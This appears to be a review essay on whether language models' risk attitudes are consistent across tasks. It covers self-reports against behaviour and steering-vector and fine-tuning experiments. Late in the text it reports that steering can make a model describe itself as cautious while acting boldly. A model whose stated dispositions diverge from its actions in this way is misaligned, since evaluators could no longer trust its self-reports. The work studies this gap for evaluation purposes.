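To measure repeatability, the researchers ran each model 30 times under each of three fixed conditions per job. They calculated the standard deviation of its danger ratings as a percentage of their mean, and how often it made its most common decision when its ratings were similar.

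| Model | Variation in ratings, average over jobs | Most common decision: navigation | Triage | Investing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.2% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.0% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 89% | 91% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.0% | 94% | 100% | 70% |
| Grok 4 | 16.1% | 78% | 66% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Max | 20.2% | 100% | 93% | 96% |

Most of the models are highly repeatable, and Sonnet 4.5 is almost perfectly repeatable. Qwen's high average variation comes mainly from navigation, where its ratings varied by 51.6%. Low ratings may explain part of this, because a standard deviation of 5 points is 50% of an average rating of 10 but only 10% of an average rating of 50. Grok's decisions were the least repeatable in navigation and triage, but not in investing.

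### Do the models keep their order?

Sun and colleagues then ranked the models in each job by AUC, from most cautious (1) to boldest (6). The last column gives the sum of each model's three ranks.

| Model | Navigation | Triage | Investing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
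| Qwen3-Max | 4 | 5 | 5 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 17 |

Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. The six models form 15 pairs. All 15 are in the same order in triage and investing, so tau is 1.00 (p = 0.003). Between navigation and either of the other jobs, ten pairs are in the same order and five, all involving Grok, are reversed, so tau is 0.33 (p = 0.469).

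The researchers compare all three rankings at once using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). They report a W of 1.00 (p = 0.017) after excluding Grok. They disclose the exclusion, but they left Grok out because its rank in navigation does not match its other two ranks, which is the kind of disagreement W is meant to measure.

With all six models, the average total is 10.5 and the squared differences from it sum to 97.5, so

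W = 12 × 97.5 / [3² × (6³ − 6)] = 0.62.

The usual approximation gives a p-value of about 0.10. It is rough for so few models, but the result is also not significant at the 5% level when checked against an exact table. The test statistic is 3 × 5 × W, or 9.29, and the University of York's *Upper Critical Values for the Friedman Test* gives a minimum of 9.857 for significance at that level.

Grok's poor repeatability does not justify the exclusion either. Its danger ratings in navigation varied by 24.3%, less than half as much as those of Qwen, which stayed in the analysis. Excluding any model other than Grok would have lowered W to 0.56.

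Still, the agreement among the other five models is unlikely to be luck. Three random rankings of six models would order five of them the same way about once in 2,600 tries, even if researchers could choose which model to drop. But most of this evidence comes from the match between triage and investing. Given that match, 26 of the 720 possible navigation rankings, or about 4%, would also agree with the other two after dropping one model. These calculations assume the models are independent, which they may not be.

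An operator who wanted a cautious drone pilot and chose Grok, the most cautious model in triage, would get the boldest pilot of the six. This counts against Sun and colleagues' suggestion that operators can use a model's risk attitude in one domain to predict its behaviour in others.

### Is the drone pilot bold?

Grok's reversal may also come from how the researchers score navigation. They treat vertical moves as corrections for the wind, but the wind pushes the drone only left or right, and vertical moves mostly help it get around walls. A map with more walls may therefore produce both more vertical moves and a higher danger rating, so a model can appear to become more cautious as danger rises when it is only following the available route.

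The index also drops sharply for flights with no vertical moves. For a flight of 20 moves up, down or right, it is −13.8 with no vertical moves, −2.9 with one and +2.9 with nineteen, so the first vertical move changes the index almost twice as much as the next eighteen combined. If many flights had no vertical moves, k-means would probably put them in their own group, leaving four groups for all the other flights.

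Another problem is that the model rates the danger after seeing a summary of the flight, which includes the number of collisions, the remaining battery and the reason the flight ended. A model that fails to notice the danger during the flight and hits several walls may afterwards rate the flight as very dangerous. In the analysis, it then looks like a model that recognised the danger and flew boldly anyway, which is the confusion the researchers wanted to avoid.

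Ratings made during the flight would be better evidence. The model gave a number with every move, which the prompt described as a risk estimate from safe to dangerous. But the researchers interpreted it as an estimate of the wind and used only the later rating in their main analysis.

These problems make the navigation ranking less reliable for every model. If the index does not measure caution, Grok's last place does not prove that its risk attitude is inconsistent, and the other models' similar ranks in navigation, triage and investing are weaker evidence that their attitudes are consistent.

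### Triage rules and market forecasts

In triage, a model may make a cautious choice just by following the protocol. Level 1 is for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment, and level 2 is for other high-risk cases. Levels 3 to 5 are for stable patients and depend on how many resources each patient needs. A model may choose level 3 instead of level 4 because it predicts that the patient will need more tests, yet the analysis counts this as a more cautious attitude to risk.

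The task's scoring also penalises underestimating a patient's urgency more than overestimating it. If the penalty for missing a critical patient is five times the penalty for treating a stable one urgently, a risk-neutral agent that knows these penalties should treat a patient as urgent whenever the chance of critical illness is above one in six. Its choices would look cautious, although it only minimises the expected penalty.

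In investing, a model's allocation also depends on its forecast. In the prompt, the researchers ask for each asset's trend before the allocation. At the expected return they list, the high-volatility asset would still lose value over 60 steps about 35% of the time, even if the market stayed calm throughout. If a model predicts that such a decline will continue, it will buy less of the asset, whatever its attitude to risk.

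The researchers list a single expected logarithmic return for all three assets. If it applies to each of them, the high-volatility asset gains about 0.093% per step on average in a calm market and the low-volatility asset gains 0.082%, so a model would give up little by avoiding the high-volatility asset.

### A shared rating habit

Following a triage protocol cannot by itself explain why the models rank in the same order in investing. A real risk attitude could explain it, but so could the way each model uses the rating scale.

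Suppose the model with an AUC of 2.1 gives danger ratings between 20 and 100, and a second model makes the same decisions in the same situations but rates each situation 20 points lower. The second model's fitted curve lies 20 points further left, and its AUC is about 1.8. It appears more cautious because it takes the same precautions at lower danger ratings. If its ratings are lower in every job, it will appear more cautious in every job, even though the two models always act alike.

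Researchers could check for this by comparing the models' decisions in identical situations without using the ratings. If GPT-5.2 still took more risk than Sonnet 4.5 in both triage and investing, rating habits could not be the whole explanation. Researchers could also state the probability of harm, so that a rating of 60 would mean the same thing for every model.

In triage and investing, the model also rates the danger as part of its decision. In investing, the rating comes just before the allocation in the answer format, so a model that has rated the market risk at 80 may choose an allocation that fits that number. This similarity in format could help explain why results from these two tasks agree better with each other than either does with navigation. Human risk measures also agree better when their tasks share a format.

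The risk attitude that Sun and colleagues found to be stable also differs from the one psychologists expected to be stable. Blais and Weber define a person's attitude to perceived risk as how steeply their likelihood of doing something falls as it seems riskier. The closest equivalent here is β, and the models' ranking on β changed from task to task. Sun and colleagues suggest that β depends partly on the task, for example on how the danger ratings are spread and what the decision categories mean.

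The AUC measures the height of the curve, which can also depend on expected benefits. Weber and her colleagues treat perceived benefits as a separate influence on risk-taking, but Sun and colleagues did not ask the models to rate the benefits. A model with a high AUC in investing may tolerate more risk or expect a higher return.

### The same order at different levels

Even if the models ranked in the same order in every domain, they could all take more risk in investing than in triage. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the models' decision thresholds vary between domains, so they claim only that the ranking is consistent.

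The researchers' categories could not be used to test level consistency anyway. Category 5 always means "non-urgent" in triage, but in investing it means whichever group of portfolios has the most money in the high-volatility asset. If all the participants had been timid, the least timid portfolios would still have been category 5. An AUC of 3 can represent very different degrees of caution in the two tasks. To compare levels, the researchers would have to state the odds and assign values to the outcomes in each task, so that every decision implied a value of the risk-aversion parameter r.

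### A narrow range

The 100 people ranged from strongly cautious to strongly aggressive, while the six models' scores fell in what the researchers call a narrow band near the human average. The researchers suggest that training on feedback from many people averaged out individual differences. But they did not test base models, so they cannot tell whether the band was wider before this training.

Part of the difference comes from the sample sizes. If scores follow a normal distribution, the range between the highest and lowest scores averages about 5.0 standard deviations for 100 scores and about 2.5 for six. The models would therefore cover only about half the human range even if they varied as much as people do. The human scores may also be noisier, because people had at most 15 minutes for each job, and noise widens the range.

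A fairer comparison would count how many models score within the middle half of the human scores. If six models' scores were drawn independently from the human distribution, the chance of all six falling in that half would be 1 in 64, so finding all six there would be some evidence that the models' range is narrower than the human one.

Risk preferences have varied much more with other models and tasks. Ouyang and colleagues describe the preferences of their 50 models as diverse, though many of those models were small and older, which may explain much of the difference.

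## Self-reported risk-taking compared with behaviour

A questionnaire takes only a few runs per model, while simulated jobs take hundreds, so a questionnaire would be a much more efficient test if a model's answers predicted its behaviour. People's questionnaire answers hardly match their behaviour in risk tasks. Among the 50 models Ouyang and colleagues studied, self-described risk type predicted some choices but not others.

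### Personality profiles and the card task

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave language models two standard psychological questionnaires. The Big Five Inventory measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The Self-Regulation Questionnaire measures self-control and goal-directed behaviour. Models trained to follow instructions gave steadier answers than their base models, and their traits correlated much as they do in people. For example, higher self-regulation was associated with higher conscientiousness and lower neuroticism.

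The researchers then tested whether these profiles predicted behaviour in 12 instruction-trained models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They measured risk-taking by how many of the 32 cards a model turned over in the Columbia Card Task. Other tasks measured social bias, honesty and sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion.

Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, but that is well above the 5% that chance would produce, so the answers were not entirely unrelated to behaviour. Of the significant associations, 52% ran in the direction that psychologists find in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. The direction varied between traits, tasks and model families, so a new model's profile would be little help in predicting its behaviour.

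Han and colleagues also prompted the models to play a character with strong self-regulation, which is associated with less risk-taking in people. The models' self-reported self-regulation rose with all three versions of the prompt, but their choices in the card task did not change reliably.

However, neither questionnaire includes questions about risk, and even in people, broad traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour above about 0.2. The researchers also fitted the relationship separately for each model, using the variation between system prompts, temperatures and repeated runs. A perfectly consistent model would give the same answers and turn over the same number of cards every time, leaving no variation to correlate. The results are therefore better evidence about changes within a model than about whether a questionnaire can identify the most cautious of several models.

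### An earlier questionnaire about risk

A year earlier, Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models*, had used a questionnaire that does cover risk. They gave 12 models a 50-item version of DOSPERT, with ten items for each of five domains. The models rated how likely they were to do each thing from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the totals to percentages of the maximum, so the lowest possible score is 20%.

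| Domain | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 52 | 74 |
| Recreation | 52 | 82 |
| Finance | 36 | 80 |
| Health and safety | 20 | 52 |
| Ethics | 20 | 28 |

Zeng and colleagues reported five repeated tests for six of the models, and the standard deviation of the total score was between 0.4 and 2.2 points. Totals varied much more between models, from 38.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61.2 for Llama 3.2 3B. They concluded that models have relatively stable risk traits, but five runs with the same prompt show only that the scores are repeatable.

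Even within the questionnaire, the models' ranking depends on the domain. The correlation across the 12 models, calculated from the published scores, is 0.83 between finance and health but only 0.06 between finance and social decisions. Some items also describe behaviour that a model cannot engage in, such as smoking a pack of cigarettes a day. A model's answer that it is unlikely to do so may reflect what it has learned to say about smoking more than any attitude to risk.

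### Intentions about one game

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) suspected that broad traits were the wrong predictor of behaviour. They used the theory of planned behaviour, according to which an action depends most directly on the intention to do that specific thing. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

The researchers therefore wrote questions about the card task itself. On a scale of 1 to 7, a model rated statements about the next 20 rounds, such as "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently". In another version, the statements referred to a gain-seeking strategy. The model then played the rounds. In each, the prompt stated the gain per card, the number of loss cards among the 32 and the penalty for hitting one. Hitting a loss card also wiped out the round's gains.

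The researchers scored how closely the model's play matched the strategy in the questions. A positive correlation means a model followed a strategy more closely when it had expressed a stronger intention to do so. Neither prompt told the model to be consistent.

The study tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. Each model ran with 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and random seed for each of the two strategies, which made about 54 pairs of self-report and behaviour per model. In one condition, the questions and the game were in the same conversation. In the other, they were in separate conversations with the same settings, so the model could not see the questions or its answers while playing the game.

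The table shows the average correlations within models. The specific questions are about intentions, except those on honesty, which are about attitudes. The last column gives the correlation for the better of the two Big Five traits that the researchers chose for each task.

| Behaviour | Specific questions, same conversation | Specific questions, separate conversations | Best Big Five trait, same conversation |
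|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking (cards) | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.03 |

For the card task, the Big Five correlations with behaviour were 0.06 for openness and 0.02 for neuroticism, and neither differed significantly from zero. Intentions had a stronger correlation of 0.22 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.30), but this reduces the typical error in predicting the model's play by only about 2%. Kocielnik and colleagues describe the specific questions about intentions as predicting behaviour about as well as they do in people, but they base this on the average correlation of 0.40 across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, and risk-taking had the weakest correlation of the three.

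The correlation also varied widely between models. It was 0.78 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.53 for Qwen3-235B, 0.50 for Mistral Large and 0.29 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the other seven models it was between −0.21 and 0.17, none of them significant. Without Claude Haiku 4.5, the average correlation would fall to about 0.14. Self-reported intentions may be informative for a few models, but a tester would have to run the game to find out which ones.

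### A common cause or priming

A model's self-reported risk-taking can match its behaviour for two reasons. Both may have a common cause, such as a tendency learned in training. Or the self-report may prime the behaviour, because the questions and answers are still in the conversation when the model makes its choices. Questions about seeking gains, for example, may make a model take more risks for a while even if it has no general tendency to do so.

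Both explanations predict a positive correlation within one conversation. In separate conversations, an earlier answer cannot influence the game, so any remaining correlation has to come from the model itself or from settings that the two conversations share, such as the system prompt.

The number of cards that the models turned over is direct evidence of priming.

| What came before the game | Average cards turned over |
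|---|---|
| Questions about a loss-averse strategy | 8.1 |
| No questionnaire | 8.9 |
| Big Five questionnaire | 13.2 |
| Questions about a gain-seeking strategy | 18.9 |

To see how large these differences are, suppose each card is worth 15 points, the penalty is 75 points, and two of the 32 cards are loss cards. Turning over 7 cards avoids both loss cards about 60% of the time and earns 34 points on average, the highest average for any number of cards. Turning over 19 cards avoids them only 16% of the time and loses 18 points on average. If all combinations of gains, penalties and loss cards in the game are equally common, a risk-neutral player turns over about 8 cards on average.

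The models played close to the risk-neutral average both without a questionnaire and after the questions about loss aversion. Questions about a gain-seeking strategy more than doubled the number of cards, although nobody had told the models to adopt that strategy. The models also played more boldly after the Big Five questionnaire, which does not mention the game. A researcher who asks a model about risk and then tests it in the same conversation may be measuring the effect of the questions.

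Kocielnik and colleagues also used the same-conversation data to compare answers about the two strategies under otherwise identical settings. The more strongly a model favoured one strategy over the other, the more its play differed between them, with a correlation of 0.46. This comparison removes the effect of a model giving high ratings to everything, but not the effect of priming, because the model could still see the questions.

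When the researchers separated the conversations, the correlation for the card task fell from 0.22 to 0.12. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.06 to 0.26, so the data are compatible with no fall or with a complete loss of the correlation. The result for sycophancy is much clearer. Models gave in to the user 55% of the time without a questionnaire, but almost never after questions about independent judgement. The correlation between intentions and sycophancy disappeared when the conversations were separate.

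Noise may explain part of the weak result for cards. The models' self-reports about the card task correlated at 0.23 between the two conditions, and their play correlated at 0.41. If we treat these figures as reliabilities, noise alone would limit the correlation between self-reports and play to √(0.23 × 0.41), or about 0.31. An observed correlation of 0.12 would then correspond to about 0.39 without noise. This correction is rough, because the change of context also lowers both figures, but it suggests that testers should average many self-reports before concluding that they are useless.

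The separate-conversation result matters most for deployment because an investment assistant normally starts work without a risk questionnaire in its conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend separate conversations for any self-report meant to predict deployed behaviour. On the card task, using a self-report from a separate conversation to predict behaviour reduces the prediction error by less than 1%.

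The researchers repeated the experiment with 30 personas, including a professional racing driver and a retired businessman. Self-reports generally became more consistent between conversations, but they still predicted behaviour poorly. When self-reports and behaviour were measured in separate conversations, their correlation in the card task was only 0.10. An operator could therefore give an assistant a cautious persona and get consistently cautious answers about its intentions, but still know little about how it will act.

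A questionnaire might be more useful for choosing between models than for predicting changes within one. Models with higher average neuroticism turned over fewer cards, with a standardised coefficient of 0.63. But this result comes from only 11 models in the same-conversation condition. It was also one of only two significant results among eight comparisons between a trait and a task, and the other significant result was in the opposite direction to the one expected.

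### Stated principles and actual choices

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices imply. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied this distinction to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They asked each model to choose between general principles, then gave it specific scenarios in which each option corresponded to one of the principles. For risk, they used six general questions and 39 scenarios.

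The researchers measured stated preference by asking each general question in 11 wordings. If a model endorses a principle in 9 of the 11 but follows it in only half of the scenarios, the deviation is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. The average deviation for risk was 0.47 for GPT-4.1 and 0.26 for Gemini. A model that always endorsed one principle and then chose at random would score about 0.5, so GPT-4.1's stated principles were poor predictors of its choices. On one of the six questions, GPT-4.1 always endorsed a principle and never followed it, a deviation of 1.

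Small samples account for some of the deviation. Each general question had only six or seven scenarios, and a model that favoured a principle 80% of the time in both settings would still score about 0.16 on average. Some scenarios also don't test the principle well. In one, the model chooses between a sure $50 and an even chance of $100 or nothing, and a second version adds that most players recently took the gamble. Both options have an expected value of $50, so a risk-neutral model can follow the crowd without contradicting itself.

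Gu and colleagues left Claude out of the comparison because, on average, 84% of its answers to the general questions were neutral, although it did choose in the scenarios. A model that does not state a principle may still choose consistently, but this method cannot detect that consistency. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how the method of eliciting preferences affects the gap between stated and revealed preferences.

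Like Kocielnik and colleagues, Gu and colleagues warn against asking for principles and choices in the same chat. When a model's stated principles are still in the chat, its choices tend to follow them, which would make the deviation between the two look smaller than it is in normal use.

### Preferences that don't carry over

Research on other preferences suggests that the problem extends beyond questionnaires. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models chose between pairs of outcomes involving religions, animals, countries or policies. A ranking fitted to some of these choices predicted 94% of the others, yet the paper reports a gap between the preferences and the models' behaviour. Even if a ranking accurately predicts answers to new questions in the same format, that doesn't guarantee that the preferences will influence what a model does elsewhere. A utility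 function fitted to choices between lotteries could have the same limitation.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to preference questions with their choices in games. It uses only the final round of each game, because a model that looks ahead might choose differently in earlier rounds even with the same preferences. Predictions based on the answers differed from actual play most consistently in how much money the models earned for themselves.

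Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, ask a similar question because of its bearing on misalignment. They consider it a precondition for misalignment that a model's preferences influence its behaviour, since otherwise the model couldn't act on preferences that conflict with human interests. These three studies give a reason to test whether a risk score carries over to behaviour, but they aren't evidence that it doesn't, because none of them measures risk attitudes.

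### The cost of a missed diagnosis

The comparison closest to a real decision under uncertainty comes from medicine. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on cases of possible heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. For each patient, a model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, it estimated the probability that the patient had the condition.

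With both pieces of information, the researchers could calculate how much worse a model treated a missed illness than a false alarm. Leaving deferral aside, a model that minimises expected cost should diagnose the condition when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN),

where p is the probability of illness, c_FP is the cost of a false alarm and c_FN is the cost of a missed illness. If a missed illness is nine times as bad, the model should diagnose the condition above a probability of 10%. If it is only three times as bad, the threshold is 25%.

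Yamin and colleagues then asked the models to state these costs themselves, both for the task in general and for particular patients. All the models struggled to do this accurately, and the costs fitted to their decisions described those decisions substantially better than the stated costs. Suppose a model says that a missed illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm but acts as if it were three times as bad. If a patient has a 15% chance of illness, the model would diagnose the illness if it followed its stated costs, but it would actually rule the illness out.

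Unequal costs can make a risk-neutral model look cautious, as in the triage task, so having unequal costs is not quite the same as having a risk attitude. But the method separates a model's estimate of the danger from its response to it. It relies on the model's own probability estimates, which are another kind of self-report, but the results did not change significantly when the researchers asked for the probabilities in other ways or added noise to them.

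## Whether an induced risk attitude carries over to other tasks

A model's self-reports may match its behaviour only because the questions primed its choices. Researchers can test for a shared disposition more directly by changing the model. If the same disposition shapes its choices in a card game and a balloon game and its answers to a questionnaire, an intervention that makes it more risk-seeking in one should make it more risk-seeking in the other two.

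This test can miss a shared risk attitude or falsely suggest one. If the model's behavior changes on only one task, the intervention may have altered something specific to that task and missed the shared disposition. If behavior changes on every task, the intervention may have altered something else that affects them all, such as a tendency to answer with large numbers.

Researchers have changed models in two ways. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters by training it further on selected examples. Steering changes the model's internal calculations while it answers, without changing its parameters.

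### How a steering vector works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every word or piece of a word, and the next layer takes these lists as input. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to these lists.

To build a steering vector, researchers usually run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as instructions to take risks and instructions to avoid them. They record the model's activations at a chosen layer, average them for each set, and subtract the cautious average from the risk-taking one. The difference is a direction from caution towards risk-taking, at least for these prompts.

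They then scale this direction to a length of 1 and add it while the model answers a different question:

h′ = h + ασv.

Here h is the original list, v is the steering vector, σ is the standard deviation of the model's normal activity along v, and α is the dose. A dose of 1 pushes the model one standard deviation towards boldness, and a dose of −1 pushes it equally far towards caution. The vector's effect is the difference between the model's answers at these two doses.

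Steering doesn't change the prompt, so researchers can apply the same vector while a model fills in a questionnaire and while it plays a game in a separate conversation.

### Nine ways to make a model bolder

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik and colleagues built steering vectors in nine ways, using four kinds of material.

| Material | Example of the bold side |
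|---|---|
| Task instructions | "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible" |
| The model's own choices | Versions of the game in which it turns over many cards |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | A person who "seeks thrills and adventure" |
| Big Five profiles | A person who is outgoing, imaginative, calm, careless and disagreeable |

They tested the vectors on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B. In the Columbia Card Task and the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, the models decided in advance how many cards to turn over or how many times to pump the balloon. The score was the log odds of choosing more than half the maximum. The models also answered DOSPERT and a Big Five questionnaire, which the researchers scored by how closely the answers matched the personality profile of human risk-takers.

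Almost any vector changes a model's answers a little, so the team also tried eight random vectors on each model. They divided every effect by the standard deviation of the random vectors' effects and counted it only if the result exceeded about 3.5 in the intended direction. They also averaged over 20 variations of the set-up so that the results did not depend on any one of them. Some variations gave the model an unrelated role, such as makeup artist.

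The table gives the median effects in these units. Each test combines one vector-building method, one model and one game.

| Material | Tests in which behaviour changed | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
| Own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0 of 24 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
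| Big Five profiles | 0 of 16 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The last two kinds of vector, both built from descriptions of people, changed self-report in 31 of 40 tests and behaviour in none. The steered models described themselves as bolder but played much as before, which matches earlier experiments with persona prompts. Even at eight times the standard dose, the average effect on behaviour stayed below 1.5 units, and some vectors meant to make Qwen bolder made it more cautious in the card game.

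These vectors may have affected the games less because of how they were recorded. The researchers recorded most of them while the model read neutral text, but recorded the task-instruction vectors at the point where the model makes its choice. To check whether this mattered, they also gave the models the original descriptions and instructions as ordinary prompts. The prompts typically had about 11 times the effect of the vectors at the standard dose. Even so, behaviour accounted for only about 15% of the total change after descriptions of people, compared with 51% after task instructions. Descriptions of people can therefore affect play, but they mostly affect self-report.

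### From one game to the other

Kocielnik and colleagues built a vector from a model's own choices. They gave the model 32 versions of the card game with different gains, penalties and numbers of loss cards, then compared its internal activity in the 16 versions where it tended to turn over the most cards with its activity in the other 16. They did the same with versions of the balloon game.

The resulting vectors had by far the largest effects on behaviour, but only in the game they came from. For one vector built from balloon choices, the bold push made the odds of choosing more than half the maximum pumps about five times as high as the cautious push did. The same vector raised the corresponding odds in the card game by only 3%. Overall, vectors built from a model's own choices kept 7% of their effect in the other game (95% interval 3% to 13%).

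A vector that changed a general willingness to take risks should have kept much more of its effect. These vectors may instead have changed how the model judges the odds. With the payoffs from the earlier example (15 points per card and a penalty of 75), removing one of the two loss cards raises the risk-neutral choice from 7 cards to 13 or 14. A vector built by comparing such games may simply represent good odds, and adding it may make the model play a bad game as if it were a good one. The model's risk attitude would then be unchanged, so there would be no change to carry over to the balloon game. Researchers could avoid this by building the vector from a comparison of bold and cautious answers to the same version of the game.

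### Risk or large numbers

Task instructions changed both self-report and behaviour, but this does not establish that they changed a disposition underlying both. A model told to flip as many cards as possible may choose a large number just to follow the instruction, regardless of the risk.

Kocielnik and colleagues therefore built twelve more vectors from surface features of the prompts and questionnaires. One came from the contrast between "Always turn over many cards" and "Always turn over few cards". Neither sentence mentions risk, yet this vector changed play in the card game about 1.5 times as much as the vector built from the instruction to take maximum risks.

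They then removed from each steering vector whatever it had in common with the surface vectors. If q is a surface vector of length 1, the part of v that lies along q is (v·q)q, so the cleaned vector is

v − (v·q)q.

After the team removed all twelve cues, the task-instruction vectors kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour (95% interval 18% to 47%), compared with about 65% of their effect on self-report. Averaging the results another way gives 14% instead of 32%. At every dose the team tried, the remaining effect on behaviour was too small to count by their criterion. The vectors built from a model's own choices kept 74% of their effect on behaviour, so they depended much less on these cues.

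The cleaning may also have removed part of a real change in risk-taking. In both games, a player takes more risk by choosing a larger number, and the researchers acknowledge that the cue may be part of the intended strategy. A task where the riskier answer is the smaller number would separate a preference for risk from a preference for large numbers. Buying insurance is one example, because a bolder agent would pay less for it. A vector that only favours large numbers would make a model look bold in the card game but cautious about insurance.

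### Separate directions

The vectors that changed behaviour were nearly perpendicular to those that changed self-report. When the researchers removed everything the behaviour vectors shared with the vectors built from descriptions of people, the behaviour vectors kept 92% to 97% of their effect on play.

Near-orthogonality alone is weak evidence about whether one disposition or two produce the answers. Vectors in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 numbers, and two random vectors of that length have an average absolute cosine of only about 0.01. Nearly orthogonal vectors can also change the same behaviour. The task-instruction vectors and the own-choice vectors both changed play, yet each kind kept about 92% of its effect after the researchers removed the part it shared with the other. The stronger evidence is that, once the surface cues were gone, no kind of vector reliably changed both self-report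 and behaviour.

Self-report and behaviour may still depend on some of the same later calculations. When the researchers removed the own-choice directions from the model's internal activity throughout its calculation, rather than from a steering vector, the task-instruction vectors kept only 29% of their effect on self-report. The researchers do not interpret this result, and the shared part may just be how the model converts steering into a numerical answer. When they removed the twelve surface directions in the same way, steering no longer had its usual effect on self-report, while removing twelve random directions made almost no difference.

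### Making reports and behaviour conflict

If self-report and behaviour both came from one disposition, a single push should not make a model describe itself as more cautious and play more boldly. To test this, Kocielnik and colleagues combined a vector B that mainly changes behaviour with a vector S that mainly changes self-report:

v = (1 − w)B ± wS,

where the weight w runs from 0.3 to 0.7 and the result is rescaled before use. With a plus sign, behaviour and self-report moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. With a minus sign, they moved in opposite directions in 77%, ranging from 69% for OLMo to 89% for Qwen. If B and S acted on the same disposition, the minus sign would only have weakened or reversed the push, and both scores would still have moved together.

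These figures reflect only the direction of each change, so a tiny change in self-report counts as much as a large one. They also leave out DOSPERT for Qwen and OLMo, because the self-report vectors did not make those models' answers bolder in the first place. Including these cases lowers the 77% to about 71%. Raising w from 0.3 to 0.7 produced conflict more often (in 87% of cases instead of 66%) but reduced the effect on the card game from 42 units to 9.

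Making a model understate its risk-taking was about as easy as making it overstate it. Someone with access to a model's parameters could therefore make it give cautious answers to a questionnaire while it takes more risk.

All four models are small, because steering requires access to internal activity that developers of frontier models do not provide. Both games are artificial and involve a single decision with no feedback. The scores come from the probabilities the models assign to immediate answers, without any reasoning. Valid answers had 98% of the probability in the card game but about 4% in the balloon game, because the models rarely begin a response with a bare number. The balloon scores therefore describe answers the models would seldom give, which makes the comparison between the games less certain.

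### Steering and training with gambles

Other interventions use choices between gambles or investments, which are closer to financial decisions. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) steered Google's Gemma 2 models in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned other small open-weight models, as did Wang and colleagues.

| Study | Choices used to change the model | Tests | Transfer to other tasks |
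|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Pairs of gambles paying $0, $50 or $100 | Four other gambles, ratings of 150 everyday risks, written comments | Partly shown, but with different vectors for choices and ratings |
| Buchanan and Foster | Pairs of portfolios | New portfolios in the same task | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | Pairs of lotteries | New pairs, sets of four lotteries, two questionnaires | Shown for larger sets of lotteries and financial questions, weak in other domains |

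Zhu and colleagues had Gemma 2 9B make 3,000 choices between two gambles with random probabilities. After each choice, they kept the chosen gamble and paired it with a new one. Gambles that the model liked lasted longer, so we can infer from its choices how strongly it preferred different kinds. The researchers then asked the model how appealing each gamble was, recorded its internal activity, and used a regression to find the pattern of activity that best predicted these preferences. They used this pattern as the steering vector.

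Vectors built this way changed the model's choices in four new gambles, such as an 80% chance of $4,000 against a sure $3,000. They also changed its ratings of how risky everyday activities are. The team concludes that the new risk preferences carry over to tasks quite unlike the original choices.

But the main results for choices and ratings come from different vectors. The method produces a separate vector for each layer, and the researchers chose the most effective layer for each test, which was layer 39 for choices and layer 8 for ratings. To show that a single intervention changes both, they would have to test choices and ratings with the same vector at the same layer.

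The vectors may represent how good a gamble is rather than risk-taking. They were fitted to the model's preferences among gambles that differ in expected value as well as spread, and the best possible gamble, a certain $100, has no risk. The researchers compared them with two other vectors, but they would also need to test random vectors of the same length to rule out that any such vector would have a similar effect. In the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the vectors changed the ratings but not the choices, because the model already took the risky option every time.

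Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen β, their measure of risk aversion, in the portfolio task. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated how strongly an agent with that β should prefer one to the other, and trained the model to match that preference. They also trained it to treat identical portfolios alike, so that it couldn't do well by favouring one position.

| Target β | β measured on new pairs | Standard error |
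|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (almost neutral) | 0.000087 | 0.000003 |
| 0.0045 (risk-averse) | 0.004560 | 0.000017 |

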